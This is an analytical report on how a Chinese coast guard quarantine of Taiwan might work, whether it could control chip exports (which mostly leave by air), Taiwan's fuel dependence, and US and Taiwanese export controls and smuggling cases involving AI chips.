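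China fires no missiles at merchant ships in either CSIS scenario. The Gulf is therefore a better guide to a blockade, or to a quarantine that had led to shooting, than to a quarantine limited to a week of paperwork and two searches. Such a quarantine would raise insurance premiums and delay some sailings, but shipping seems unlikely to fall as much as it did in the Strait of Hormuz unless ships were attacked. A closer parallel is perhaps Iran's warning, by June, that it would act against ships that crossed the strait without its authorization, much as Beijing would demand declarations from ships off Taiwan. Iran, though, had already spent months showing that it might attack ships that refused.

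### Rehearsals since 2022

China began testing parts of this approach in the Taiwan Strait. In August 2022 the Maritime Safety Administration sent a large patrol ship, the *Haixun 06*, into the strait for the first time. The ship returned in April 2023, and officials in Fujian province announced that its crew would carry out "on-site inspections" of passing vessels. According to CSIS, nobody reported an inspection.

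In February 2024 a Taiwanese coast guard boat chased a Chinese boat that Taiwan says was fishing illegally near Kinmen. The two collided and two of the Chinese crew died. China responded with more coast guard patrols around the islands, and its officers boarded the Taiwanese tourist boat during this period. The patrols still enter Kinmen's waters periodically, but China doesn't keep a permanent presence there. ISW thinks the patrols matter mainly because Beijing had previously left law enforcement in those waters to Taiwan, even while denying that Taiwan had any right to it.

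China has applied similar pressure at Pratas, a Taiwanese-held outpost with no permanent civilian population, more than 400 kilometers from Taiwan. Taiwan's coast guard had "expelled" Chinese coast guard ships from the surrounding waters 13 times in 2026 by November 1, according to *Taiwan Says China Harassing Shipping With East Coast Patrol* (2026), a Reuters report on the shipping news site gCaptain.

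The coast guard has also joined the military's large exercises. In May 2024, Chinese cutters came within about three nautical miles of two smaller Taiwanese-held island groups, Wuqiu and Dongyin. East of Taiwan, other cutters surrounded a ship that appeared to be Chinese and fired water cannons in a filmed demonstration. ISW's *China Taiwan Special Report* (2025) cites Taiwanese defense officials as saying that Chinese crews practiced boarding and seizing vessels in the shipping lanes off eastern Taiwan in the days before the December 2025 exercise.

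### The patrols east of Taiwan

On May 28, 2026, the leaders of Japan and the Philippines agreed to begin talks on the boundary between their exclusive economic zones, the 200-mile areas of fishing and seabed rights. The zones overlap east of Taiwan. Beijing claims the same waters because it claims Taiwan, and it objected to being left out.

Two China Coast Guard ships began patrolling the area on June 1. Before then, the coast guard had made only occasional short trips there. Another pair relieved them on July 4, and a third pair seems to have arrived on August 4. The first pair kept their tracking signals on, but the second mostly kept theirs off, so ISW could only infer that they had stayed.

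From June 6 to 10 the coast guard ships escorted four vessels from China's transport ministry on a special traffic-enforcement operation. The ministry reported that it had "inspected" 198 passing vessels and "rectified" violations by three of them, according to Xinhua's *China concludes maritime traffic enforcement operation* (2026). Taiwan's coast guard said on June 9 that the Chinese had only radioed three merchant ships with questions about their voyages, and had not boarded, inspected or even approached any ship, according to Blanchard's *China Coast Guard harassing merchant ships* (2026).

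Both accounts can be roughly true. Four Chinese vessels inspecting 198 ships in five days would each have had to handle about ten a day, which is hardly possible if officers have to climb aboard. "Inspected" probably means that they checked the identity each ship was broadcasting. ISW thinks the three violations were the three radio calls. Neither government's statement gives the number of those crews that answered, which is what a planner in Beijing would mostly want to know.

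By November 30 China had publicized at least seven patrols, as Reuters reported in gCaptain's *Taiwan Condemns Post-election Chinese Coast Guard Patrol* (2026). They remained small and far from shore. On that day Taiwan detected two ships, one 53 nautical miles east of Orchid Island and the other 186 miles east of Green Island, both of which lie some distance off Taiwan's coast. Chinese state television footage of the previous patrol, at the end of October, showed a crew announcing by radio that it was enforcing the law and offering help to anyone who needed it. The footage included a fishing trawler, but it was unclear whom the crew was addressing.

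Counts of Chinese government ships around Taiwan suggest a much steeper increase. Taiwan detected 244 coast guard, research and other official ships in July 2026, compared with 55 in June and 58 in July 2025, according to Taipei Times' *Coast guard deploys patrols to ‘monitor’ China ships in east* (2026). These figures exclude the navy. About 60% of the ships belonged to the coast guard. If that share applies to July, the total includes about 146 coast guard ships, nearly as many as China's entire oceangoing coast guard fleet. The July total must therefore include small craft or count the same ships repeatedly, so it is a better measure of activity than of fleet size.

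### Beijing's account and Taipei's

Beijing presents the patrols as routine policing of its own waters and a necessary response to the talks between Japan and the Philippines. Coast guard spokesman Jiang Lue said the patrols ensured "orderly navigation" and protected fishermen from both sides of the strait (gCaptain, *China Coast Guard Patrols Waters East of Taiwan, Angering Taipei*, 2026). Chinese officials also accuse Taiwan's ruling party of failing to defend Taiwanese rights against Japan and the Philippines.

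Taiwan's coast guard calls the patrols "fake law enforcement, real expansion of power". Taiwanese officials believe China is practicing for a blockade, with military, paramilitary and civilian ships working together. They are especially concerned about the east coast because they expect allies to deliver wartime supplies there.

The timing supports Beijing's claim that the talks prompted the first patrol, but the talks do not explain why the patrols were still going on six months later. ISW sees a campaign of several years to wear down Taiwan's control of its surrounding waters, but it also compares the new patrols to China's behavior around the Senkakus and Scarborough Shoal, where China aims to keep rival claimants out. If that comparison holds, the patrols target Tokyo and Manila as well as Taipei. Their location fits this explanation better than preparation for an immediate quarantine,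 since most of Taiwan's trade goes through Kaohsiung and other ports on the opposite side of the island.

### Which steps China has taken

China has taken several of the early steps in the CSIS scenarios. It has publicly claimed that its law-enforcement agencies have authority over waters around Taiwan, and has sent out its coast guard and Maritime Safety Administration together. Their crews have questioned merchant ships by radio, practiced boarding, and learned to relieve one another far from home. From August 6 to 9, 2026, maritime officials in Guangdong province also declared temporary traffic controls in part of the Taiwan Strait, including some waters that Taiwan considers its own. Of these steps, the traffic controls come closest to announcing a quarantine zone.

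Beijing has not yet taken the decisive steps of ordering ships bound for Taiwan to file declarations with Chinese customs and stationing a line of cutters off Kaohsiung. Its government ships have almost always stayed outside the 24-mile line around the main island. The navy's regular presence has grown from one ship in 2020 to five or six in 2026, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited by ISW, but the scenarios involve nearly 30.

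ISW expects that Chinese ships would have to enter the 24-mile line to control access to the ports. Lee Jyun-yi of INDSR argued the opposite at a conference in Taiwan in October, saying that the Chinese coast guard could operate well beyond the waters Taiwan polices, where Taipei might struggle to respond (Yeh, 2026, *Maritime issues need framework for a crisis*). He also thinks a quarantine could go as far as halting all sea traffic to and from the island.

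Stopping ships is harder far from Taiwan, because patrols have to cover a longer ring around the island, while ships converge as they near a port. ISW's argument is therefore the stronger one for a quarantine that relies on boardings. But if most shipowners would file the required paperwork anyway, Chinese officials can check it remotely, and two ships within sight may be enough to remind captains of the rule. The 2026 patrols would suit that kind of quarantine quite well.

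### Taiwan's rehearsal

Taiwan's government held a tabletop exercise on June 25, 2026, less than three weeks after the first radio calls. The Presidential Office's *President Lai presides over eighth meeting of Whole-of-Society Defense Resilience Committee* (2026) describes it as a test of how to keep supplies moving under "high-intensity maritime coercion". The scenario was a quarantine much like the CSIS one, although Reuters called it a blockade.

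In the exercise, the China Coast Guard announces that ships entering or leaving Taiwanese ports must complete declarations through the China International Trade Single Window, an existing government website for trade paperwork. Chinese officers then move gradually from inspections to boardings, searches and seizures. Baird Maritime's *Taiwan rehearses response to potential Chinese maritime blockade* gives this outline from a briefing by Lii Wen, deputy secretary-general of Taiwan's National Security Council. The exercise is broader than CSIS's scenarios, which cover only inbound ships. Including departing ships would give Beijing records of what Taiwan sells by sea as well as what it buys.

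On the Taiwanese side, the coast guard confronted the Chinese ships while the armed forces held combat-readiness drills. Ministries ran a publicity campaign arguing that the boardings were illegal. Afterward, President Lai ordered better maritime coordination, more drone reconnaissance and closer communication with commercial shipping, according to Focus Taiwan's *Lai orders stronger maritime resilience after China quarantine drill* (2026). Communication with shipping may matter most, because officials can rehearse their own response in a tabletop exercise, but shipping companies, many of them based abroad, would decide whether to file the declarations.

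On July 1, Taipei advised crews to ignore boarding demands. In June it had told them only to ignore radio calls, which a captain can do at little risk. A captain who refuses a boarding party has to believe that the help Taipei promised will arrive in time. With two Chinese ships in the area, Taiwan can probably keep that promise. In the full CSIS scenario, it would have to choose which ships to protect, and a Taiwanese crew that got between a Chinese cutter and a freighter might start the clash Taipei wants to avoid.

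## Whether a quarantine could stop or control chip shipments

In the CSIS scenarios, Chinese officers inspect ships bringing goods to Taiwan. Nearly all the chips leaving Taiwan go by plane, so a coast guard could search every freighter off Kaohsiung and find few chips. To interfere with the chip trade, Beijing would have to control flights, restrict the supplies that fabs need, or get the companies involved to accept its terms.

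### How the chips leave

Taiwan exported $574.3 billion of goods in the first eight months of 2026, 44.2% more than a year earlier, according to *Is Taiwan’s AI engine on fire?* (Chatterjee, 2026). Data-processing machines, a customs category that includes AI servers, made up 33.5% of the total, or about $192 billion.

In 2021, planes carried 47% of Taiwan's imports and exports by value but only 0.23% by weight, DIGITIMES reported. Those figures cover all goods, including oil and steel, and predate the boom in AI servers. Worldwide, planes carry more than 99% of the trade in memory chips by value, 56% of that in servers, and about 70% of that in AI-related goods as a whole, according to *Air Cargo, Trade, and Economic Growth in 2025* from IATA, the airlines' trade association.

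Processors are worth at least as much for their weight as memory, so almost all of them probably travel by air too. The server figure probably understates the share that leaves Taiwan by air, because many of the servers that Americans buy arrive by truck from Mexico, while Taiwan's must leave by air or sea. A rack of Nvidia's processors weighs about 1.4 tonnes and sells for around $3 million, so flying it across the Pacific adds well under 1% to the price. Some racks do go by sea, though, and others could if necessary.

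Chips weigh very little. TSMC shipped the equivalent of about 15 million full-size wafers in 2025. At roughly 128 grams each, that is about 1,900 tonnes of silicon, which fewer than 20 jumbo cargo planes could carry. Casings and crates multiply the weight several times, but a small number of flights could still carry a large part of the trade. China would have to stop nearly all of those flights to cut off supply.

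Flights into Taiwan also matter. Manufacturers bring large volumes of expensive memory chips into the free trade zone at Taoyuan, Taiwan's main international airport, according to Chuang in *AI boom fuels cargo surge at Taoyuan Airport's free trade zone*. An AI processor is unfinished without its memory, so interrupting flights from South Korea could delay packaging in Taiwan even if all outbound flights left on time.

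### Controlling the airspace

ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, assigns each part of the sky to a flight information region, where one authority coordinates civil air traffic. Taipei's controllers run the region around Taiwan, but Taiwan is not a member of ICAO and has little recourse when China changes the rules in a neighboring region. A legal note from the U.S. military's Indo-Pacific Command gives the example of M503, a route along the Taiwan Strait. In January 2018 China began sending northbound flights along it, in breach of a 2015 agreement with Taiwan. Taipei asked ICAO to mediate, and ICAO did not acknowledge the request. In January 2024 China moved the route six nautical miles east, to within 4.2 miles of Taipei's region.

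China has also briefly restricted airspace near Taiwan, as it did during the August 2022 drills. In April 2023, Chinese aviation officials announced a three-day flight restriction in Taipei's flight information region, then cut it to less than 30 minutes after Taiwanese officials protested (Taipei Times, 2023). China's live-fire zones in December 2025 forced airlines to cancel 36 domestic flights and kept some international flights from passing through Taiwan, according to Taiwan's aviation authority (Taipei Times, 2025).

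Those restrictions applied to every plane in the area, whatever it was carrying, and ended within days. In a quarantine, Beijing would have to choose which planes may fly and keep doing so for weeks. That is much harder with planes than with ships. A cutter can block a freighter's path and put officers aboard. A fighter pilot can fly alongside a cargo plane and signal the crew to turn, but if they refuse, the pilot can only let them go or shoot. The international convention on civil aviation forbids firing at civil aircraft in flight, and after shooting down a cargo plane, Beijing could no longer credibly claim that the quarantine was customs enforcement.

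*How China Could Blockade Taiwan*, a CSIS report by Lin, Hart and colleagues, treats closed airspace as part of a blockade. In one of its milder scenarios, the Chinese military declares a zone closed to ships and aircraft and patrols it from the air, relying heavily on drones because Taiwan's air defenses are still working.

### Pressure on airlines and chipmakers

Beijing could control many more chip shipments if airlines complied without being intercepted. In 2018 China's aviation regulator told 44 foreign airlines to stop listing Taiwan as a country on their websites, and nearly all of them made some change. Beijing could similarly demand a cargo list for every flight to or from Taiwan and threaten an airline's landing rights in Shanghai if it refused. The large freight companies are exposed to such threats. FedEx, for example, has its main Asian hub in Guangzhou.

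But airlines also answer to the governments that license them. Washington could forbid FedEx to hand over its cargo lists, and Taipei could do the same with China Airlines and EVA Air, the two big Taiwanese carriers, which both fly freighters to the United States. Because chips are so light, those two airlines could keep much of the trade moving on their own. Pressure on foreign airlines would therefore work better for gathering information than for stopping shipments. Even that information would be incomplete, because a cargo list might show a packaging plant in Malaysia or a server factory in Mexico but not who ends up with the chips.

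Beijing already has legal control over some of the chip trade. DIGITIMES described Hong Kong in 2022 as the dispatch center for Taiwan's chip-parts warehousing, and Chinese officials could tighten inspections there immediately without sending ships. But much of what passes through Hong Kong supplies factories on the mainland, so tighter inspections would hurt China first.

Beijing could also pressure chipmakers directly. TSMC has fabs in Nanjing and Shanghai that make older chips, and Chinese officials could shut them or harass their managers until the company stopped serving a particular American customer. This seems unlikely to work on its own, because TSMC earns far more from North American customers than from Chinese ones and would lose much more by dropping Nvidia than by losing the two plants. The threat would become serious only if Beijing could also interfere with the fabs in Taiwan.

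### What the fabs need from outside

Taiwan can fly its chips out, but it needs ships to bring in fuel. It imports about 97% of its energy, according to Lin and colleagues, and it shut its last working nuclear reactor in May 2025. Its natural gas arrives as a chilled liquid on special tankers, roughly one a day. China could inspect every tanker with the one or two searches a day in the full CSIS quarantine.

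The table roughly estimates how quickly this would affect the fabs. Taiwan requires gas importers to hold at least 11 days of supply. In 2025, gas generated close to half of Taiwan's electricity, and TSMC used around a tenth of the island's electricity. The table uses 11 days, 48% and 10% for these figures. It assumes that all other power plants keep running and that people use electricity normally until the stored gas runs out. The number of days this takes is 11 divided by the share of deliveries that fail to arrive. After that, the table assumes the government gives TSMC all the electricity it needs and everyone else shares the rest.

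| Gas deliveries that still arrive | Days until storage is empty | Electricity lost after that | Cut for everyone except TSMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 48% | 53% |
| Half | 22 | 24% | 27% |
| Three quarters | 44 | 12% | 13% |

The limited quarantine in the CSIS scenario lasts about a week, so Taiwan would still have gas at the end even if no tanker had unloaded. A full quarantine of more than two weeks could empty the tanks, but only if China stopped most tankers, which goes well beyond searching a few ships.

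In the worst case, TSMC would take about a fifth of the remaining electricity while homes, hospitals and other factories lost more than half of theirs. An elected government could hardly keep that up for long. TSMC also depends on nearby companies for packaging, industrial gases and chemicals, and those companies would lose power too. So TSMC's production would probably suffer well before the grid became unable to supply the 10% that TSMC uses.

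The table is optimistic in other ways. It uses averages, but a grid has to meet demand every minute, and solar panels produce nothing at night. A blackout of even a few minutes can ruin wafers that have already spent weeks in a fab. If China turned away coal ships too, the shortage would be much worse. Lin and colleagues put Taiwan's reserves of coal and gas for power at less than two months, and with neither fuel the island would have less than a fifth of its normal electricity. But if Taiwan rationed gas from the first day and power plants burned it at half the usual rate, 11 days of storage would last 22 days even if no tankers arrived.

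The fighting in the Persian Gulf in 2026 partly tested this weakness. Qatar, whose tankers leave through the Strait of Hormuz, had been supplying roughly 30% of Taiwan's gas. Taiwan's exports still reached a record $82.4 billion that August, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan's August exports hit record high on AI-related demand* (2026). Taiwanese buyers presumably found gas elsewhere, but that would not help if Chinese ships were turning tankers away from Taiwan.

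Fabs also depend on other imports. Helium, which they use to cool wafers during processing, usually travels as a very cold liquid that starts to boil off after about six weeks, so nobody can keep a large stock in that form. Japanese companies make most of the photoresist, the light-sensitive coating used to print patterns on wafers, and it spoils within months. A coast guard could more easily stop helium and bulk chemicals, which come by sea, than photoresist and urgent spare parts, which can come by plane.

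A ban on new machines would take longer to hurt. Taiwan imported $40.1 billion of chipmaking equipment in 2025, up 69.3% from 2024, according to *近期 AI 發展趨勢對台灣經濟影響*, the Taiwanese central bank's review of AI's effects on the economy. Existing fabs could run without the next delivery, but TSMC's 13 new plants could not open on time. Losing foreign engineers would hurt sooner than a ban on machines, but not immediately. Toolmakers such as ASML keep service teams in Taiwan that include many local people, so the absence of visiting specialists would affect fabs only as difficult repairs piled up.

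Withholding fuel makes more sense as a way to break Taiwan's will to resist than as a way to control where its chips go. The shortages would give Beijing great power over Taiwan, but Taipei would decide who lost electricity first, and it might cut off the fabs last. If a shortage did reach TSMC, it would cut off Apple, Nvidia and Chinese phone makers together, and Beijing could not spare the customers it favors.

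### Letting the chips through

*The Real Threat to Taiwan*, a 2026 *Foreign Affairs* essay by Eyck Freymann, a fellow at Stanford's Hoover Institution, describes a quarantine that leaves chip supplies alone. In his scenario, dozens of Chinese coast guard vessels begin "routine customs inspections" near Taiwan's main ports, and Chinese aviation officials demand manifests from arriving and departing flights. Nearly all shipping companies and airlines comply at once, because they fear seizures and their insurers would not cover them if they resisted. Soon almost every ship and plane going to or from Taiwan stops first in Fujian, the Chinese province across the strait.

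Beijing insists that the quarantine is not a blockade, and ordinary trade continues. China bars weapons, parts Taiwan could use to make weapons, and American military advisers. Politicians from Taiwan's ruling party may have trouble getting exit visas, as may TSMC's process engineers and their families. AI chips can still go to the United States, "at least for now".

If Washington accepts the arrangement, Taiwan gradually loses the means to defend itself, and Beijing can tighten the rules whenever it likes. If Washington resists, it risks starting the war and the market panic that China has so far avoided. The United States could also disable the fabs to keep them out of Chinese hands. In an interview for the Freeman Spogli Institute's *Uniting America's National Powers to Prevent a War Over Taiwan*, Freymann compared that option to a red button labeled "the financial crisis that ends my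 presidency". He expects Beijing to bet that no president would press it.

The scenario's weakest assumption is that everyone would comply quickly. Airlines filed flight plans when China declared its air defense zone in 2013, but that took little effort. Landing in Fujian would use extra fuel, add hours, and take a plane bound for California in the wrong direction. Taoyuan alone handles several hundred flights a day, and sending them all through airports in Fujian would cause the disruption Beijing is supposed to be avoiding. China would probably have to exempt most flights. Insurance is also a weaker obstacle than Freymann suggests. Several governments covered their airlines against war risks when private insurers withdrew after September 2001, and they could do it again.

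A flight that stopped in Xiamen with Nvidia's newest processors would also put them within reach of Chinese customs officers. Washington has spent years trying to keep such chips out of China, so it could hardly let American companies use that route. Chip flights are therefore most likely to comply quietly with the mildest demand, filing a manifest online, which would give Beijing information but not access to the chips.

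Freymann also argues that the quarantine would eventually give China the lead in AI. By controlling what leaves Taiwan, Beijing could withhold chips from American buyers. To get chips for itself, it would need TSMC to defy American rules and supply Chinese customers, while still receiving machines and parts from the United States and its allies. Freymann expects that once Taiwan can no longer arm itself, it will eventually lose its ability to refuse, and China will gain the fabs intact. He may be right, but that outcome would require a slow political defeat of Taiwan, and the customs rule would be only the first step.

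### Buying TSMC under pressure

*Silicon Hegemon* (2023), by Gabriel Collins and Andrew Erickson of Rice University's Baker Institute, describes a faster way to the same result. Its scenario begins in May 2027 with intermittent live-fire exercises all around Taiwan. Planes must land at Xiamen or Quanzhou before going on to the island, and ships must stop for inspection in a Chinese port or off the coast of Fujian. Xi Jinping personally assures TSMC's suppliers and customers that the company's shipments are safe, and so are the coal and gas for the power plants that serve its fabs. Most air cargo companies stop flying anyway. Food and fuel run low, unemployment rises, and the United States does not send its forces through the exercise zones.

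On August 1 the heads of SMIC and China's state chip investment fund call TSMC's chairman. They offer to buy 51% of the company, whose market value has dropped from $700 billion to $300 billion since the exercises began. China will protect all traffic to and from the island if TSMC and Taipei agree, but the exercises may go on for weeks or months if they refuse.

At those prices, a controlling stake would cost about $153 billion. These figures are out of date because TSMC's value passed $1 trillion in 2025, but a Chinese state lender could still raise the money. Finding sellers would be harder. TSMC's chairman cannot sell other people's shares. Collins and Erickson found that American investors held 41% of the shares traded in Taipei and 68% of the certificates that represent TSMC shares in New York. American courts or regulators could freeze sales made under military threat. Taiwan's government,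 the largest shareholder through its development fund, could also block a deal, as it did when China's Tsinghua Unigroup tried to buy into three Taiwanese packaging and testing firms in 2015. Collins and Erickson want to make this power explicit by giving the government a "golden share" that carries a veto over any takeover.

The assurance about fuel also has a problem, because Beijing could not easily deprive the rest of the island of power while keeping TSMC running. Power plants feed a common grid, so gas delivered for the fabs would also supply everyone else unless Taipei chose to cut other users off.

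Chinese ownership of TSMC would not guarantee working fabs. Collins and Erickson point out that staff could refuse to work for Beijing, sabotage equipment, or stop taking the extra care that advanced chipmaking demands. Foreign suppliers could also stop doing business with the company. But Collins and Erickson doubt that America's allies would cut off a Chinese-owned TSMC, because their own economies would suffer badly. They compare this to the West's reluctance to sanction Russian oil after the invasion of Ukraine. Washington sanctioned Russia's two largest oil companies in October 2025, more than three years into the war, which suggests that such reluctance can fade, though slowly.

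Collins and Erickson themselves call the scenario unlikely. The more plausible part is that, after a sale, Beijing could keep selling chips to American companies and reward countries that cooperated, setting the United States, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands against one another. It could try a weaker version without owning anything, by speeding some countries' cargo through inspection and delaying others'.

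### Two readings of the silicon shield

The journalist Craig Addison used "silicon shield" as a book title in 2001, and Tsai Ing-wen, then Taiwan's president, took up the idea in *Foreign Affairs* in 2021. According to a commentary from King's College London, she argued that an invasion would disrupt the world economy so badly that Taiwan's allies would have to defend it. Some Taiwanese apply the same reasoning to a quarantine and expect chip buyers to break it. The Economist's *Any Chinese curbs on Taiwan’s trade would carry big economic costs* reports that other observers think the world might instead accept Beijing's demands so that shipments continue, because nobody can do without the chips.

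Governments whose countries buy Taiwan's chips would help break a quarantine only if they thought it endangered their supply more than a fight near the fabs would. They could plausibly think that about an invasion or a long blockade, when the supply is already collapsing. They are less likely to think it about a quarantine while planes are still leaving Taoyuan on schedule and a clash at sea could stop them. They would have to expect China's terms to get worse and accept an immediate risk to prevent a later loss. They would also need a practical way to help, such as escorting gas tankers, and some confidence that China would let the escorts through.

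Acceptance of a quarantine would depend first on Beijing keeping chips moving and on buyers believing it would continue to do so. Many companies would want to believe it. The Economist expects Western customers to complain at the first hint of disruption, since they remember the 2021 shortage. Freymann told Fox News (2026) that losing access to advanced processors could bring down the whole AI investment boom, and governments have no strategic reserve of chips to release as they do with oil. But in Freymann's scenario, the rule that allows chip exports also blocks weapons from entering Taiwan. The Taiwan Relations Act commits the United States to supplying those weapons, so a president could not agree to the rule as a purely commercial matter.

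Acceptance of a quarantine that lets chips through looks more likely in the first weeks, because no buyer has lost anything yet, and less likely with each new condition. This limits how Beijing could use its control. It could probably collect cargo lists for months without provoking a serious response, but holding back Nvidia's orders would give Washington a reason to intervene that it had lacked.

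Taipei could also make airlines choose early between its rules and China's. It could forbid any plane carrying chips to stop in Fujian or file papers with China, accepting that some foreign airlines would stop flying to Taiwan rather than defy Beijing. American buyers would then be short of chips because of a Taiwanese decision as well as a Chinese one, and they might find it easier to pressure Taipei than Beijing.

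## American and Taiwanese restrictions on chip exports to China

China would need ships and aircraft to interfere with chips leaving Taiwan. The United States already uses export licenses to control where many of those chips may go, and Taiwan has begun to add its own restrictions.

### How a chip comes under American control

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, decides which goods need an export license. It sorts AI chips mainly by total processing performance, which is the number of trillions of operations a chip can do each second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H200 does about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800. It runs twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, which gives the same score.

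The strictest category covers chips that score 4,800 or more, according to Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025). It also covers chips that score at least 1,600 and have a "performance density" of at least 5.92, which is roughly the score per square millimeter of silicon. Without the density test, a buyer could replace one big chip with several equally efficient small ones. Servers that contain these chips need a license too.

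Officials reject nearly all license applications under a "presumption of denial," while an exporter has a real chance under "case-by-case" review. Washington can therefore allow or block a trade by changing the review policy, without changing the thresholds. BIS also keeps an Entity List of companies that need a license even for goods that others can buy freely. Huawei has been on it since 2019 and SMIC since 2020.

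The foreign direct product rule extends American export controls to goods made abroad with American technology, software or equipment. Every advanced fab uses some of these, so the rule covers practically all advanced chips, including a chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan and sells to a customer in Shanghai. Such a sale would normally be outside the reach of American law. A foundry that ignored the rule would risk losing its American machines and software.

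Enforcement still depends on the foundry knowing who its customer is. In 2024 analysts found a TSMC chip inside a Huawei AI processor. TSMC had made it for Sophgo, a Chinese design company, apparently without knowing where it would end up. American rules now presume that a logic chip from a 16-nanometer or newer process is a restricted data-center chip unless the foundry or packaging company shows otherwise (ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures*).

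### From October 2022 to November 2026

The Biden administration issued the first of these rules on October 7, 2022. That rule restricted a chip only if it had both a high performance score and fast links to other chips. Nvidia therefore slowed the links and sold China modified versions called the A800 and H800. The Chinese company DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s to train its V3 model, which drew worldwide attention in early 2025.

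A revision in October 2023 dropped the test for links between chips. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, it also required a license to sell controlled chips anywhere in the world to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries. In December 2024 BIS added high-bandwidth memory and more foreign-made chipmaking equipment to the controls. By then, Japan and the Netherlands had restricted their own exports of chipmaking equipment.

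In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licenses for AI chips worldwide, on terms that varied by country group. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but formally removed most of it only in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

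The Trump administration has both tightened and loosened the controls on China. In April 2025 it began requiring a license to export the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to stay under the 2023 thresholds. It reversed that decision in July, and in August Nvidia agreed to pay the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China. On December 8 President Trump offered China the much stronger H200 in exchange for a 25% fee to the US government, according to JD Supra.

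### What China may buy

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since January 15, allows case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance under 21,000 and memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes a second. These limits are just high enough to include AMD's MI325X.

| Chip | Approximate score | Memory bandwidth (gigabytes per second) | License applications for China |
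|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 15,800 | 4,800 | Case by case |
| AMD MI325X | 20,900 | 6,000 | Case by case |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | 36,000 | 8,000 | Presumption of denial |

The exporter has to certify that the sale will not delay any American customer's order or use foundry capacity that American customers need. Shipments of a product to China may not exceed half of the company's shipments of that product to users in the United States. This cap rules out chips designed only for China, because they have no American shipments. The Chinese buyer has to screen its own customers, including those who rent the chips remotely, and an American laboratory has to test samples from each shipment.

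The chips must also ship to China from the United States. An application to send the same H200 directly from Taiwan still faces a presumption of denial. A legal H200 therefore crosses the Pacific twice, first to the American laboratory and then to its buyer. The detour is probably also meant to raise revenue. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports but not on imports, and Washington raised tariffs on chips with the same performance thresholds at the same time, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026).

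Until November 19, 2026, Chinese companies could also rent restricted chips in foreign data centers. Under a rule that took effect that day, exporters need a license if they know that a data center anywhere in the world will provide Chinese companies with computing power above a combined score of 12 million, or about 760 H200s or 330 B200s. DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s would have scored about 32 million. Data centers that already exceed that threshold have 90 days to obtain a license.

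The November rule also requires licenses for AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for many American companies operating there. Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick judged these countries to pose a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion. The main changes that Morrison Foerster lists do not alter the January terms for the H200.

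### Taiwan's restrictions

In June 2025 Taiwan added Huawei and SMIC to its list of restricted companies, so Taiwanese firms need a permit to supply them. The listing did not cover other Chinese customers, which left a large gap for AI chips because Taiwanese companies assemble most of the world's AI servers. Stopping TSMC from making chips for Huawei does not prevent a Taiwanese distributor from sending finished servers to other customers in Shenzhen.

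Such a shipment could break American law, but Taiwan did not treat it as a crime. Prosecutors in the port city of Keelung had to rely on allegations of document forgery when they detained three people in May 2026 over roughly 50 servers with Nvidia chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan weighs criminal ban on AI chip exports to all of China*.

In June 2026 Bloomberg reported that Taipei was considering controls on AI chip sales to every customer in China, probably with a performance threshold like the American one. By October Taiwan planned to add AI servers and the latest chips to its list of controlled exports, and smugglers would face up to five years in prison. The economy minister, Kung Ming-hsin, said some controls would match American ones because Taiwan had made "quite some commitments" in its trade agreement with Washington (Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan targets illicit AI server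 exports to China with five-year prison terms*).

Taiwan had not adopted the controls by early December. On December 6 the economy ministry said it was still studying wider restrictions and discussing them with companies (Stan 2026, *Taiwan says it is working with the US to stop AI servers*). One difficulty may be that the United States keeps changing its threshold. If Taiwan had copied the 2023 threshold, its courts could now be jailing people for selling a chip that the United States is willing to license.

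### Smuggling

In August 2026, Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people, including employees of Nvidia and the American server maker Super Micro. According to Stan, prosecutors accuse the group of falsifying documents to get 74 servers containing Nvidia's B300 processors into China through Japan and Indonesia. Customs stopped 56 more from leaving Taiwan. The charges may well come from further investigation of the Keelung case, since the number of seized servers is similar and the earlier shipments also went through Japan.

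A B300 server normally holds eight chips, so the 74 servers would have carried about 590. In a far larger American case, prosecutors allege that people connected with Super Micro, including one of its founders, illegally moved at least $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips to China, according to EconoTimes' *Taiwan Weighs Tougher AI Chip Export Controls on China* (2026). Assuming roughly $50,000 for each chip and its share of the server, that is about 50,000 chips.

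Estimates of the total number of AI chips smuggled into China are very uncertain. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, put the number for 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Court cases cannot narrow that range much, because they cover only the smugglers who were caught.

Nvidia itself has since come under suspicion. Johnson cites reports of $12 billion in chip deals between Nvidia and the Chinese company Megaspeed, and some of those chips may have gone to China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November amid a scandal involving a Megaspeed associate, and the new American rule followed within days. On December 4 Nvidia disclosed that its board was investigating possible export violations and that it was re-evaluating some shipments in Taiwan. Taiwan's main stock index fell 5.1% on the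 next trading day.

### Chinese companies' access to chips

The controls have made computing power scarcer and more expensive for Chinese AI companies. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in the AI supercomputers it tracked, and China about 15%, but its data covered only a fraction of the world's AI supercomputers. American companies also spend far more on data centers, so the controls cannot explain the whole difference.

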